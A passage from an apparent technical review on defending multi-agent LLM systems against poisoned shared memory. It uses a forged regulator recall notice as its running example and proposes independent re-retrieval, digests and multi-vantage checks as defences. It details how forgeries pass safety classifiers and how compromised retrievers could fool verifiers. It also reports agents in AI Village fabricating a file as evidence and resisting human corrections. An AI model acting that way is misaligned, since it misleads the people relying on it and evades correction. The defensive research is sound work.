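Four safety classifiers, which are models trained to flag harmful or manipulative text, checked the documents and the agents' reports. The paper's abstract states that none of them detected anything, but its detailed results show that two flagged some of the text. AprielGuard, which ServiceNow trained specifically to catch memory poisoning, and IBM's Granite Guardian missed everything. LlamaGuard 3 flagged 20% of the final reports, and WildGuard flagged 30% of them and 14% of the documents on upload.

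The documents seem to have got through because of their official tone. When the researchers reduced five of them to blunt instructions to include the identifier, WildGuard blocked four, and AprielGuard and Granite Guardian blocked one each. The forged valve notice would be even harder to catch this way, because it gives no instruction and a genuine withdrawal notice could use exactly the same words.

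Ahad and colleagues also tested whether three published methods for diagnosing agent failures would find the cause in 64 cases where the planted document was known to be responsible. One method attributed all 64 failures to the model. Another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory. The third returned "memory_ambiguous" every time. The abstract reports only the first result, as though it were the general outcome.

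The danger they describe is still real, because a company that blames the model may retrain it and leave the false entry in place, so the failure returns. The researchers call this the Misattribution Gap and offer a proof that auditing the model alone cannot distinguish a poisoned memory from a badly trained model. The proof is narrower than it sounds, since the logs they define include the text each agent retrieved, and an investigator who read it would find the policy the agents had followed. Removing stored documents one at a time and rerunning the system identified the document responsible in 21 of 24 usable cases, with no false alarms in 14 clean ones.

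In the valve case, even a careful reader of the logs could easily conclude, wrongly, that the regulator had made a mistake, because the logs would trace the analysts' finding to a notice under the regulator's address.

### How far this carries over to the valve agents

The experiments give good reason to expect that the analysts would usually believe the notice. The experiments covered small and large models, stores and search tools, and text falsely presented as team experience, company policy and outside reporting. In each setting, at least some agents gave up correct answers or followed false guidance. How often agents would believe a poisoned page cache is still a guess, because no study combined a direct write, a real source's address and the absence of any true copy.

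*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* tested agents with forged notices claiming that an earlier record had been amended, much as the forged valve notice in the example claims that the regulator has withdrawn the recall. Most versions were dated earlier than the record they claimed to correct and lacked an archive reference. Claude Opus 5, reading the store itself, accepted such a notice for 31 of 180 facts. Without these two clues, it accepted the notice for 175 of 180, although the genuine record was still in the store. GPT-5.6-sol accepted 172 with the clues and all 180 without them. A retriever that had seen the regulator's real notices could easily avoid leaving such clues.

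However, these tests used invented facts. A real analyst might know that regulators rarely withdraw a recall so soon, or look for confirmation elsewhere if it had the tools. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues saw low acceptance with some open-ended prompts, which suggests that this can happen.

Once one agent has accepted a falsehood, the others have less evidence for judging it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* examines how far one bad fact spreads among three roles that share a store. Falsehoods can also spread without an attacker. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a real case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. OpenAI's o3 referred to a mailing list that did not exist and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude created an empty file with a convincing name, and the other agents took the file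 as evidence that the list was real. The agents each spent more than eight hours on the resulting confusion and resisted repeated human corrections.

The writer agent is the most vulnerable because it is allowed to read only the analysts' reports. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* tested five strong models in a similar role. When the agent reporting to them had accepted a falsehood, they repeated it in 751 of 757 trials. They made no errors in 780 trials when they also received the original source, even though the agent reporting to them was still wrong.

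## How does independent re-retrieval expose a fabricated document?

The forged valve notice contradicts the regulator's page, but an agent that reads only the cache cannot detect this. In independent re-retrieval, a separate component, the checker, looks for such contradictions.

The procedure below combines methods from web archiving, page monitoring and citation checking. No published experiment has tested the whole procedure against a compromised retriever, so the evidence for each step comes from one of those three fields.

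### The procedure

1. Read the cache entry. Note its text, its claimed source and its time of writing, along with the passage that other agents have relied on.
2. Fetch the claimed source again without using the shared cache or the retriever. If no usable page comes back, the verdict is *unreachable*; go to step 7.
3. Strip menus, advertisements and formatting from the stored text and from the fresh page, using the same software for both.
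4. Compute a digest of each stripped text. If the digests are equal, the verdict is *match*; go to step 7.
5. If the digests differ, compare the two texts and mark the changes.
6. Look for the passage in the fresh text. If the page still contains it and none of the changes contradicts it, the verdict is *changed but still supporting*. Otherwise the verdict is *mismatch*.
7. Record the verdict, the time of the check, both digests and a copy of the fresh page.

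Step 2 fails if the checker reads the copy it is supposed to test. This is an easy mistake because looking in a cache first is normally good engineering. *RefVerifier* (2026) describes a tool that checks the references in scientific manuscripts. The tool looks for a cited paper first in a local cache and the user's uploads, then in online databases, and stops at the first valid PDF. It then confirms that it has the right paper by comparing the title and embedded details with the reference. That suits a reviewer who just needs to read the paper. In the valve system, the same search would find the forged notice, confirm that its title was right and compare the forgery with itself.

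There may be other caches between the checker and the regulator's server. The checker can ask them for a fresh copy with a "no-cache" instruction, but the web's caching standard, the RFC Editor's *HTTP Caching*, makes such instructions advisory, so a cache may ignore them. An "Age" field in the reply means that the regulator's server did not produce or confirm the page for this request, but a reply without the field may still have come from a cache. These caches would normally hold a real but slightly old copy of the notice, so the main risk is a misleading verdict just after the regulator revises the page. The problem is much more serious if the retriever can influence the checker's route.

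Fetching a page and extracting its text typically takes several steps. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of the citations that AI search tools give, the researchers' software followed redirects to the final address, opened the page in an automated browser and extracted the main text, with two other extraction methods in reserve. It then discarded any result that was suspiciously short or looked like a bot-blocking message. The valve checker needs this last filter too. Without it, the checker would mistake a page reading "please confirm that you are human" for the regulator's notice and wrongly flag an honest retriever.

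### Digests and passages

Stripping comes before the digest because whole web pages rarely stay identical. In *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, Aturban, Klein and colleagues (2023) tested 16,627 pages from 17 web archives, which should never change. They downloaded each page 39 times over 442 days and computed a digest every time. Of these pages, 88.45% produced more than one digest, and about one in six of those produced a different digest on every download. The digests covered images, style sheets and scripts as well as text, so a change to any of the 201 images on one archived NASA page would have changed its digest. Archives also add banners that show current information about the archive.

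Digests of the readable text alone change much less often. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) reports a nine-day study of pages cited by AI search engines. Each day the researchers stripped each page to its text, computed a SHA-256 digest and compared it with the previous day's. They counted a site as changed if any of its cited pages had a new digest. Most of the leading sites showed no change from one day to the next, but the *Runner's World* site showed a change in every daily comparison. The researchers suspected timestamps, session codes or advertising slots, though they did not check. They concluded that equal digests rule out a change in content, but different digests do not prove that anyone edited the page. The procedure therefore stops at step 4 if the digests are equal and compares the texts if they differ.

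If the retriever stores summaries instead of copies, the digests will almost never match, even when the summary is accurate. Every such entry goes to steps 5 and 6, and a person or a model has to judge whether the page supports the summary.

Software can search for copied text directly. W3C, the organisation behind many web standards, defines a way to do this in its standard for annotating web pages. An annotation stores the exact passage and a little of the text before and after it, with formatting tags removed. The surrounding text helps software find the right spot and can also reveal a misleading match. Suppose the regulator's page contains the sentence "Reports that the regulator has withdrawn this recall are false." A search for "the regulator has withdrawn this recall" would succeed, although the page says the opposite, but the neighbouring words would reveal the problem. Exact matching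 can also miss a passage that has been honestly reworded, for example from "has withdrawn" to "withdrew", even though its meaning has not changed.

The checker should use the sentence that the analysts cited in their findings as the passage. The retriever must not choose the passage, because it might pick the valve's model number, which appears in both the forged notice and the real one.

### Four verdicts and what to do about each

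| Verdict | What the checker found | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Match | The stripped texts are identical | Keep serving the entry and note when the check took place |
| Changed but still supporting | The page has changed, but it still contains the passage and nothing contradicts it | Replace the stored text with the fresh text and keep the old version on file |
| Mismatch | The page loaded, but the passage is missing or contradicted | Stop serving the entry, warn its readers and investigate |
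| Unreachable | No usable page came back | Label the entry unverified, try again later and delay any serious decision that depends on it |

The checker should keep *unreachable* separate from its match and mismatch verdicts, because failed retrievals are common. In *Verified Misguidance*, the software retrieved only 231,105 of 396,670 cited addresses, or 58.3%. Most failures came from bot blocking, pages that would not render, and formats such as PDF. Treating every failure as a mismatch would flag many honest entries, while treating failures as matches would let a compromised retriever file its forgeries under addresses that block automated visitors. Failures were most common on forums and question-and-answer sites, and an attacker could easily find that out.

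Other systems also distinguish the two kinds of failure. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant that reads documents to answer questions. It returns "not_found" only if it read the document successfully and the answer wasn't there. It has four other results for failures that a user or operator could fix, such as a scanned PDF that the software cannot read. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), on AI agents in the earth sciences, describes a project whose tools had been filling gaps with synthetic data. The developers banned this, and a tool that cannot reach its real source must now report the failure and name what is missing. The equivalent rule for the valve checker is that it must never fall back on the cached copy.

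### Checking the valve notice

Suppose that the checker runs at 10:00 on Monday, after both analysts have cited the notice. The cache holds this text:

> Recall notice 27, Model K valve. Updated 2 March. The regulator has withdrawn this recall. Operators may return affected valves to service.

The checker fetches the regulator's page and, after stripping it, gets this:

> Recall notice 27, Model K valve. Updated 12 January. This recall remains in force. Operators must take affected valves out of service.

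The digests differ. The heading is the same, but everything after it has changed. The sentence that the analysts cited is missing from the page, and the page contradicts it, so the verdict is *mismatch*.

A less thorough check would have passed the forgery. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and Huber, 2026) evaluates the citations in AI research reports by fetching each cited page and checking whether the link works, whether the page is on topic and whether it supports the claim. The valve citation would pass the first two tests, because the address is real and the page is about the right recall, but it would fail the third. Real reference lists contain similar cases. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) audited 50 survey papers on AI and found that 13 of the 9,012 references it could check were probably invented or mixed details of real works with false ones. One gave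 the correct identifier for a real paper called *Self-Refine*, but with invented authors and a longer title.

The valve checker also differs from these citation checks in that it compares the source with the cache entry rather than with an analyst's report. Analysts can misread genuine pages. Onweller and colleagues found that the factual accuracy of two leading models' citations fell by about 42% on average as the number of tool calls rose from 2 to 150. If the checker compared the regulator's page only with the finished report, it could not tell an analyst's mistake from a poisoned entry.

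Other combinations of stored text and live page show how the verdicts relate to the retriever's honesty.

| Stored at 09:00 | Page at 10:00 | Verdict | Did the retriever forge the entry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The regulator has withdrawn this recall." | "This recall remains in force." | Mismatch | Yes |
| "This recall remains in force." | The same sentence, followed by a new helpline number | Changed but still supporting | No |
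| "This recall remains in force." | "The regulator has withdrawn this recall." | Mismatch | No, the regulator changed the page at 09:30 |
| "The regulator has withdrawn this recall." | "The regulator has withdrawn this recall." | Match | Yes, but the regulator really withdrew the recall at 09:30 |
| Either sentence | "Please confirm that you are human." | Unreachable | The check cannot tell |

### What a mismatch proves

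In the third and fourth rows, the verdict gives the wrong impression of the retriever. The check tests whether the claimed source serves the stored text now, not where that text came from. If the source doesn't serve it, the checker infers that the retriever may have fabricated the entry.

The inference rests on four conditions:

- The retriever stored what the source sent.
- The source did not change between the two fetches.
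- The source sends the same text to every visitor.
- The software extracted both texts in the same way.

If all four conditions hold, the stored text and the fresh text must agree. If they disagree, at least one condition is false, but the disagreement alone does not identify which, and only a failure of the first condition is the retriever's fault.

The third condition fails completely for some sources. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines Poison Fountain, a feed of documents with planted errors, such as a nonexistent version of the Python programming language. The feed generates new text for every request. Among 2,000 documents the researchers collected, every error they confirmed by hand appeared only once. Even if an honest retriever stored one of these documents faithfully, the checker would never see it again. Ordinary sites also vary their text by country, device or login.

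The details of a mismatch can make some explanations less likely. A rotating advertisement would not reverse the conclusion of a recall notice. The regulator could have revised the notice between 09:00 and 10:00, but then its page would probably carry Monday's date instead of 12 January. Fabrication is then a good explanation, though the checker still does not know whether an attacker wrote the false notice or the retriever's model made it up. The analysts should stop using the entry either way. Because the checker sees the full page, the procedure would also catch an error that Kaynar and colleagues' monitor mostly missed, in which an agent draws a false conclusion from truncated data.

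A match shows only that the source serves the stored text at the time of the check, which is normally all a reader needs to know. It does not show that the retriever is trustworthy, because the retriever may have stored many genuine pages along with a forged one.

### Pramana's citation check

*Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a standard record that would let anyone repeat such a check. It is meant for regulated businesses such as lenders and insurers, whose auditors may want to examine an agent's decision long afterwards. When an agent cites a document, the record contains the claim, the agent's identity, the document's address, a word-for-word excerpt and the time of retrieval. An extension adds a digest of the source as it was then, and a signature.

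The verifier is software that fetches the cited source again, looks for the excerpt, and returns VERIFIED, REJECTED or UNVERIFIABLE. It must also reject the citation if the digest of the newly fetched content doesn't match the recorded one.

If the compromised retriever had to file such a record with the forged notice, it would fail at least one of the two tests. If it recorded the forgery's digest, re-fetching the regulator's page would produce a different digest. If it fetched the real page and recorded that page's digest, the digests would match, but the page would not contain the forged excerpt.

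A compromised retriever might still get around the record by quoting something harmless. In Kadaboina's worked example, the software checks only that the excerpt is present, and the design deliberately avoids using AI models to verify citations. A record could therefore pair the false claim that the recall is over with a genuine excerpt giving the valve's model number. The cache would also have to check that the digest matches the text it serves, or the retriever could attach a valid record of the real notice to the forged one.

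The digest rule catches fabrication because it rejects any difference, so it also rejects pages that have changed legitimately. Correcting a telephone number alters the digest just as reversing a recall does. Every entry that the four-verdict procedure would label *changed but still supporting* becomes REJECTED, and if the digest covers the page's raw code, even a change that no reader could see is enough. The rule works better in Kadaboina's example, where an insurance agent cites section 3 of version 1.2 of an internal policy. A live recall notice can change at the same address, but the policy's address includes the version number, and a numbered version should never change, so a new digest is good evidence of tampering.

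Kadaboina assumes that the registry of sources is honest, that nobody has broken the cryptography and that the verifiers run uncompromised code. Pramana doesn't prevent an attacker from putting a fabricated document at an address they control. A retriever could set up a convincing copy of the regulator's site, cite its address and pass every test, unless someone noticed that the address was wrong.

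Caching can also defeat the check. Each company supplies its own software for fetching sources, and Kadaboina lists caching among the advantages of this arrangement. If that software read from the shared valve cache, the verifier would find the forged excerpt, reproduce the forged digest and return VERIFIED.

For the paper's formal verification, Kadaboina wrote a mathematical model of the protocol's life cycle, and a program explored all 38,563 states that three small versions of the model could reach. It found no violations of five rules, such as that the system issues each claim only once and never both suppresses a claim and shows it to a user. These are useful guarantees about record-keeping, but they do not measure how many forged documents the check would catch or how many honest pages it would reject. The worked example ran on simulated document stores. The paper's one experiment tested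 AI models as reviewers of computer code, and Kadaboina says it does not validate Pramana.

### Evidence-first verification

In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) presented Sauron, a system that grades an agent's finished work against a list of criteria. They call it evidence-first because it relies on a claim only after checking it against its source. In one example, a user asks an assistant to review February's spending and update a report on saving for a house. The assistant replies that it has done so, and Sauron must check whether it did.

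One model, the investigator, searches the records of the task and proposes claims. Each claim includes a locator, the exact location of the supporting evidence. A separate verifier fetches the evidence from that location itself. If the claim is exact, such as that the savings goal is $20,000, software compares it with the stored value. If the claim needs interpretation, a fresh model call judges it, seeing only the claim and the cited material so that the investigator's reasoning doesn't influence the judgement. The verifier rejects any claim whose source it cannot fetch. For example, it rejected a claim that the assistant had emailed the report.

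Verifying claims improved accuracy modestly. Sanayei and colleagues measured accuracy with F1, a score that penalises both missed failures and false alarms. On a test set of 860 criteria, the full system scored 0.96 out of 1. Turning off verification lowered the score by 0.03 and the cost by 40%. The whole gain came from the model that judged interpretive claims, which suggests that a checker for stored summaries would benefit from a similar component.

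Sauron would probably accept the forged valve notice, however. It mostly re-retrieves the recorded events and final files of the task under review. Those records would show that the analyst requested the regulator's notice and received a text withdrawing the recall, so the verifier would find that they support the analyst's claim. Sauron can optionally repeat requests to read-only outside tools, but repeating the analyst's request would return the same cache entry. Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on reliably recorded evidence. Sauron caught 97% of failures in their tests with planted faults, but those tests excluded failures of long-term memory and interactions between agents.

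The valve system can borrow the practice of having the verifier open the source itself, but the locator would have to lead to the regulator's website instead of the log. Rejecting whatever cannot be fetched also does less harm in Sauron than it would in a cache of web pages. A rejected claim goes back to the investigator, which can look for better evidence, whereas a cache that deleted every unreachable page would lose a large share of its genuine entries.

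### Authenticity and truth

Fetching the same source again tests the stored text's authenticity, meaning whether it matches the source, but not whether the source is correct. To establish that, the checker or a person needs a second source with independent knowledge, such as the valve's manufacturer.

| Situation | Regulator's page, fetched again | Manufacturer's website |
|---|---|---|
| The retriever forged the notice | Contradicts the entry | Contradicts the entry |
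| An intruder edited the regulator's page | Agrees with the entry | Probably contradicts it |
| The regulator published a mistake | Agrees with the entry | May contradict it or repeat the mistake |
| The regulator has just withdrawn the recall | Agrees with the entry | May contradict it until someone updates the site |

In the second and third rows, the entry is authentic but false, and only the manufacturer's website might reveal the problem. In the last row, the entry is authentic and true, and a checker that consulted only the manufacturer would raise a false alarm. Sources often disagree for innocent reasons, so a disagreement between two of them is weak evidence against a retriever, whereas a mismatch between a source and a supposed copy of it needs a more specific explanation. The checker must also fetch the second source from outside the shared cache, since a compromised retriever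 could forge the manufacturer's page as easily as the regulator's.

Designers of verification systems often make this distinction themselves. Kadaboina writes that Pramana can confirm that a reported laboratory value matches the patient's record, but not that the resulting diagnosis is correct. *MutMem-V2* (2026), which describes a cryptographic scheme for detecting altered or substituted agent memories, lists "semantic truth" and "model honesty" among the things the scheme does not prove.

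An authentic and true entry can still mislead readers if it is the wrong document. *MuninAI* describes a case in which an identifier leads to a real publication, but not the one the user asked about. The system quotes that publication accurately, and none of its checks detects the error. A compromised retriever could do the same on purpose by answering a question about the Model K valve with the regulator's genuine notice withdrawing the recall of another model. The checker would fetch that notice, find it unchanged and record a match. To catch the substitution, it would also have to compare the notice's subject with the analyst's question.

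## What makes the second retrieval independent?

The check on the valve notice works only if the checker retrieves the regulator's real page. A compromised retriever can prevent this by controlling something that it and the checker both use. The checker must therefore avoid the shared cache, but that isn't enough, because anything else they share can make the check fail in a different way.

### What the checker must not share

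| Shared with the retriever | How the check on the valve notice could fail |
|---|---|
| Cache | The checker reads the forged notice and compares it with itself |
| Credentials | The retriever logs in as the checker and records a *match* for its own forgery |
| Fetching code | An attacker tampers with a download library that both use, and it gives both of them the forged notice |
| Network route | Both send requests through one proxy server, and whoever controls the proxy replies with the forged notice |
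| Search index | The checker searches for the notice instead of opening its address, and finds the same planted copy |
| Model | The checker's model misreads an ambiguous sentence in the same way as the retriever's model |
| First answer | The checker's model reads "the recall is over" before it reads the page, and looks for support |

The model and the first answer matter only if the check requires judgement, as it does when the retriever stores summaries.

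If the retriever and the checker use separate fetching code, they may extract slightly different text from the same page, which can produce a mismatch even when the cache has not been poisoned. The retriever can avoid this by storing the raw page, so that the checker can extract the text from both copies with its own software.

A better search method does not solve the problem if the second retrieval uses the same search index as the first. Zhang and colleagues benchmarked PoisonedRAG and similar attacks and found that many advanced retrieval designs, including ones in which agents do the searching, remained vulnerable to poisoned collections. The checker should therefore fetch the source directly from its claimed address instead of searching for it.

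The checker and the retriever must share only the address of the regulator's page. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) distinguishes three ways in which a check can be independent. It can avoid copying the suspect result, take a fresh action to produce evidence, or draw on different tables, caches or authorities. The valve checker needs a different cache but the same authority, because only the regulator's page can show whether the stored text is authentic.

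### Three readers of one store

*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a September 2026 test of whether a reviewing agent would catch another agent's mistake. The test used three agents that read the same memory store, which held a revoked company policy and its replacement. In one scenario, the old policy allowed a software release with a single reviewer's approval, and the new one did not.

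The first agent, the executor, received a task, looked up the policy, chose an action and recorded its decision in the store. The reviewer was then asked which action the policy required, in a separately worded question that did not mention the executor's proposal. A planner answered a third question, about the next related request.

Nine models each ran through nine scenarios ten times, for a total of 810 runs. The executor chose the unsafe action, which only the revoked policy allowed, in 354 runs. The reviewer chose it too in 341 of those (96.3%).

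The reviewer was unsafe in 358 of the 810 runs, about as often as the executor. Both agents were unsafe in 341 runs; if their errors had been unrelated, this would have happened in about 156. The reviewer therefore caught almost none of the executor's unsafe choices.

The shared store explains much of this, since all three agents received the revoked policy in every run, whatever they asked. Without the executor's own record, the reviewer repeated the unsafe choice less often, but still did so in 294 of 360 runs (81.7%). Sharing a model may explain some of the rest. The number of runs implies that one model played all three roles each time, so the experiment does not show how much a reviewer on a different model would have helped.

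When the researchers filtered revoked records out of every role's reads, unsafe actions fell to 0 of 810 for each role. The filter has to cover every role, because filtering only the executor's reads would still let the reviewer and the planner read revoked records.

This fix would not help with the valve notice. The policy in the experiment was a stale one that the company itself had written, and the filter relied on the store having marked it as revoked. A forged notice would have no such mark, so the same filter would pass it to every analyst. The result about review still applies, since a third analyst who reads the cache to review the other two would read the same false entry.

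### A second attempt and the first answer

Tao and Yin tested whether a second attempt corrects an error that a tool has introduced without warning. Their agents answered questions about small data tables, such as which shop had the highest revenue. A program between the agent and its tool altered the tool's result, for instance by attaching the right amount to the wrong shop, but left the table unchanged.

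In the main comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked on 118 tasks. The program altered only the first suitable result. When there were two passes, the system always used the second answer.

| Method | What the second pass received | Correct despite the altered result |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | No second pass | 89% |
| Plain second pass | The question alone | 100% |
| Second pass told to verify | The question, the first answer as an untrusted claim, and an instruction to check the data | 90% |
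| Verification with a checklist | The same, with a list of common errors given to both passes | 97% |

The plain second pass did best, but its ten-point lead over the pass told to verify is probably exaggerated. On a separate set of 20 tasks, human raters gave both methods 100%, while the automatic scorer gave the verifying pass only 80%. The scorer seems to have missed some correct answers from that method in particular.

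Seeing the first answer could help the second pass by focusing the check on a specific claim, or harm it by anchoring the model to what it has just read. The main comparison can't separate these effects, because the verifying pass also had different instructions.

A more controlled experiment suggests that anchoring is weak when good evidence is available. The experiment used 24 tasks from three public datasets and ran each second pass twice. With clean data, passes that started from the full record of the first attempt, including the false result, got 47 of 48 answers right, while passes that started afresh got all 48. When the program altered all the relevant values again, neither method got any answers right.

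An analyst who queries the shared cache twice gets the forged notice both times, so the second query is not an independent check. The auditor in the MIMPA experiments had a similar problem because it had only transcripts to judge by. In a larger test with repeated alterations, Tao and Yin's scorer counted 101 runs out of 1,572 in which an agent checked its result and still gave the false answer. In 78 of those runs, every relevant check returned altered data. None of their main tasks offered an independent source, because all the checks used the same data files.

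A checker that has to judge summaries can still guard against anchoring with little extra work. Its model could read the regulator's page and report whether the recall is in force before being given the stored summary.

### Reading the source or a report about it

A checker may also lose its independence by letting another agent do the reading. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, published in November 2026, compared an orchestrator, or lead agent, that searched a store of files itself with one that saw only what a sub-agent reported. The tests used two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and a simpler system that the researchers built.

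| System and forgery | Wrong when the orchestrator searched | Wrong when a weaker sub-agent searched |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, a note by a supposed senior archivist | 1 of 180 | 20 of 180 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents of several kinds | 1 of 180 | 75 of 180 |
| Codex, a note by a supposed senior archivist | 0 of 180 | 44 of 180 |
| The researchers' system, several sources repeating the falsehood | 0 of 540 | 553 of 900 |

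Delegation alone did little harm. When the sub-agent was the same model as the orchestrator, these forgeries led to errors in 0 of 180 cases in Claude Code, 1 of 180 in Codex and 11 of 540 in the researchers' system. Delegation over a store without forgeries caused no errors in Claude Code or Codex.

Some of the harm came from what the weaker sub-agent left out of its reports. In the test with five forged documents, Claude Opus 5 noticed that archive details were missing in all 180 runs when it read the files itself. When it delegated the reading to Claude Haiku 4.5, the sub-agent's report mentioned the problem in only 96 runs. Opus 5 still gave the false answer in 21 of those 96 runs, so the missing warning is only part of the explanation. Opus 5 also made about half as many tool calls when it delegated. The researchers suspect that a finished report leaves it no occasion to check, but they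 did not test this.

Direct reading protects an orchestrator only against forgeries it can recognise. The orchestrator in Codex accepted the five forged documents in 99 of 180 trials when it searched alone, and delegation raised the figure only to 122. The valve checker has an advantage here because it only needs to compare the forged notice with the regulator's page, even if nothing about the notice looks odd.

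The second retrieval is less independent if the agent doing it asks a sub-agent what the page contains. Researchers tested two remedies for this kind of delegated reading, against a baseline of 15 errors in 40 trials. Requiring the sub-agent to quote the original record left 3 errors, and warning that the store might be unreliable left 1. These results are too close to rank, especially since repeated tests of the same fact disagreed 13% of the time. Both remedies assume that the sub-agent is honest and has access to the true record, but a compromised retriever could invent the quotation.

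### How many retrievers can settle a disagreement?

Suppose the retriever reports that the recall is over and the checker reports that it is in force. The company would see the same two reports whether the retriever had forged the notice or the recall was over and an attacker controlled the checker. The disagreement shows that something is wrong, but not which component is at fault. Details such as the page's date may make one explanation more likely, but the company needs further evidence, such as a third retrieval, for a firm answer.

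Adding more retrievers allows a vote. Let *n* be the number of retrievers and *f* the largest number that could be bad, and assume that all the honest ones return the same true text. Bad retrievers may misbehave in any way, including by colluding to return identical forgeries. Computer scientists call such components Byzantine.

If at most *f* retrievers are compromised, detecting a forgery takes *f* + 1 retrievers. At least one of them must be honest, so if all their texts agree, the texts are genuine. When *f* is 1, a retriever and one checker are enough.

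If *f* of the *n* retrievers are bad, the honest ones must outnumber them for a majority vote to identify the true text. So *n* − *f* must be greater than *f*, and *n* must be at least 2*f* + 1. Tolerating one bad retriever therefore requires three in total, and tolerating two requires five. With only 2*f* retrievers, the bad ones could force a tie.

This arithmetic holds for a given *f*, but shared components can make *f* much larger than it appears. Suppose each of three retrievers independently has a 5% chance of returning the same forged notice. The probability that a majority return it is then 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.73%. With five retrievers, this falls to about 0.12%.

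If there is also a 1% chance that an attacker has tampered with a library that all the retrievers use, the forgery wins about 1.7% of the time with three retrievers and 1.1% with five. Adding more retrievers cannot bring the figure below 1%, because the tampered library compromises them all at once.

An attacker may also be able to add voters. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an auction in which a seller's own agents keep bidding, and a buyer concludes that demand is high. The paper calls this "manufactured consensus" because many participants seem to agree but nobody has supplied new evidence. If anyone can register a retriever, an attacker can register enough of them to form a majority, so the reliability of a vote depends on the rules about who may take part.

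Voting is harder when honest participants give opinions instead of returning a text. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes a system in which some agents propose answers and others score them. The system combines the scores with a geometric median, a kind of average that a minority of extreme values cannot easily shift. In one worked example with eight honest evaluators, a good answer won against up to six dishonest evaluators. With seven, the bad answer won, although honest evaluators were still in the majority.

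Jo and Park also warn that widely varying scores from honest evaluators could give dishonest ones more influence. In the example, the honest evaluators' scores for the winning answer ranged from 66 to 100. Retrievers that return copies of one page mostly avoid this problem because honest copies should be nearly identical.

### Checking from several places

Certificate authorities, which issue the certificates that browsers check, already compare retrievals this way on a large scale. Before issuing a certificate, an authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, for instance by asking the applicant to put a particular value on the site and then fetching it.

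An attacker can defeat a check made from one place by hijacking the route. Networks announce to each other which internet addresses they can reach, and an attacker can falsely announce that it can reach the regulator's address. The authority's request then goes to the attacker's machine, which returns the expected value. *Experiences Deploying Multi-Vantage-Point Domain Validation at Let’s Encrypt*, by Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues, explains that the attacker receives a valid certificate for a domain it does not own. If the attacker can also divert the valve checker's traffic, it can pose as the regulator, and the checker's test of the website's certificate will not reveal the fraud.

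Some hijacks divert traffic from only part of the internet, so a request from elsewhere still reaches the real site. *F-PKI* (2021) notes that checking from several places defeats any attacker who cannot hijack all the routes at once. Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, has checked this way since February 2020.

The method is now compulsory. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024) records that 22 certificate issuers and four browser makers voted for it unanimously, and cites real attacks in which hijackers obtained certificates and impersonated websites. According to SwissSign, a certificate issuer, the rule requires two remote locations from September 2025, three from March 2026 and five by December 2026.

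*Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration* counts two locations as distinct only if they are at least 500 km apart. An authority that repeats a check may not reuse confirmations from an earlier attempt. Otherwise, an attacker could hijack one route at a time and collect the confirmations separately.

The rules also limit how many locations may fail to confirm the result. Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues (2023), in *How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point Domain Control Validation?*, found that adding locations and requiring all of them to agree could, at best, raise resilience to hijacks above 99%. Unanimity is stricter than a majority because one unaffected location is enough to stop a false certificate, but one faulty location can also block an honest applicant.

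Fetching from distant locations separates only the network routes. If every location runs the same software, a flaw in that software affects them all. The value that a certificate authority looks for should be the same everywhere, but web pages vary by country. The valve checker could fetch the notice from several places, but it would have to allow for legitimate differences between the copies.

*Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents SecureCollaRAG, a system designed for cases in which honest participants hold different information. Several participants retrieve documents together, and the system compares what multiple sources provide. It scores credibility with a graph neural network, a model that learns from the links between items. Wang and colleagues report that the system withstands attackers even when participants hold different kinds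 of data.

Weighing credibility makes sense in SecureCollaRAG, where participants with different documents can disagree without anyone lying. The valve check is closer to the certificate authorities' method, because all its retrievals should return the same page. SecureCollaRAG's approach would be more useful if an intruder had edited the regulator's page itself, since only other sources could then contradict it.

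## How often is the check wrong, and how much must it cover?

A checker that retrieves the regulator's page independently can still be wrong. It can raise a false alarm by reporting a mismatch for a faithful copy, or it can miss a forgery. The rates of these two errors and the time each check takes determine which entries are worth checking and when.

### The closest measurement

No study has measured either error for a shared cache that a compromised retriever fills. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) came closest with a March 2026 benchmark of NabaOS, which looks for false statements in agents' answers. NabaOS mostly compares the answers with signed records of the agents' tool calls. When it cannot record an agent's calls, it fetches every URL the agent cites and flags the citation if the page doesn't exist or differs from what the agent claimed.

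The benchmark has 1,800 cases in four languages. Of these, 600 are clean and 1,200 contain a planted error of one of six types. Basu fabricated sources by inserting citations to addresses that the agent had never fetched. NabaOS caught 78.4% of these, its lowest rate for any type of error, compared with a high of 94.2% for invented tool calls. Basu attributes the low rate to rate limits, regional blocking and changed pages. Blocking would obviously cause misses, because a checker that can't load a page has nothing to compare. A changed page would more naturally cause a false alarm, unless the system passes doubtful cases, and Basu doesn't explain how it would cause a miss.

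NabaOS also raised false alarms on 4% of the clean cases. That rate is for the whole system, including the comparisons with signed records, which don't depend on web pages. Re-fetching alone could have a much higher false-alarm rate.

The cases were synthetic, and Basu accepts that real errors may be subtler. The figures are also not fully consistent. Each error type had 200 cases, but no whole number of cases out of 200 gives the reported 78.4%. The six types were equally common and their detection rates average 87%, yet the paper reports 91% overall. A detection rate of about 80% for the valve checker is reasonable, but only as a working assumption.

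### Honest pages that fail the check

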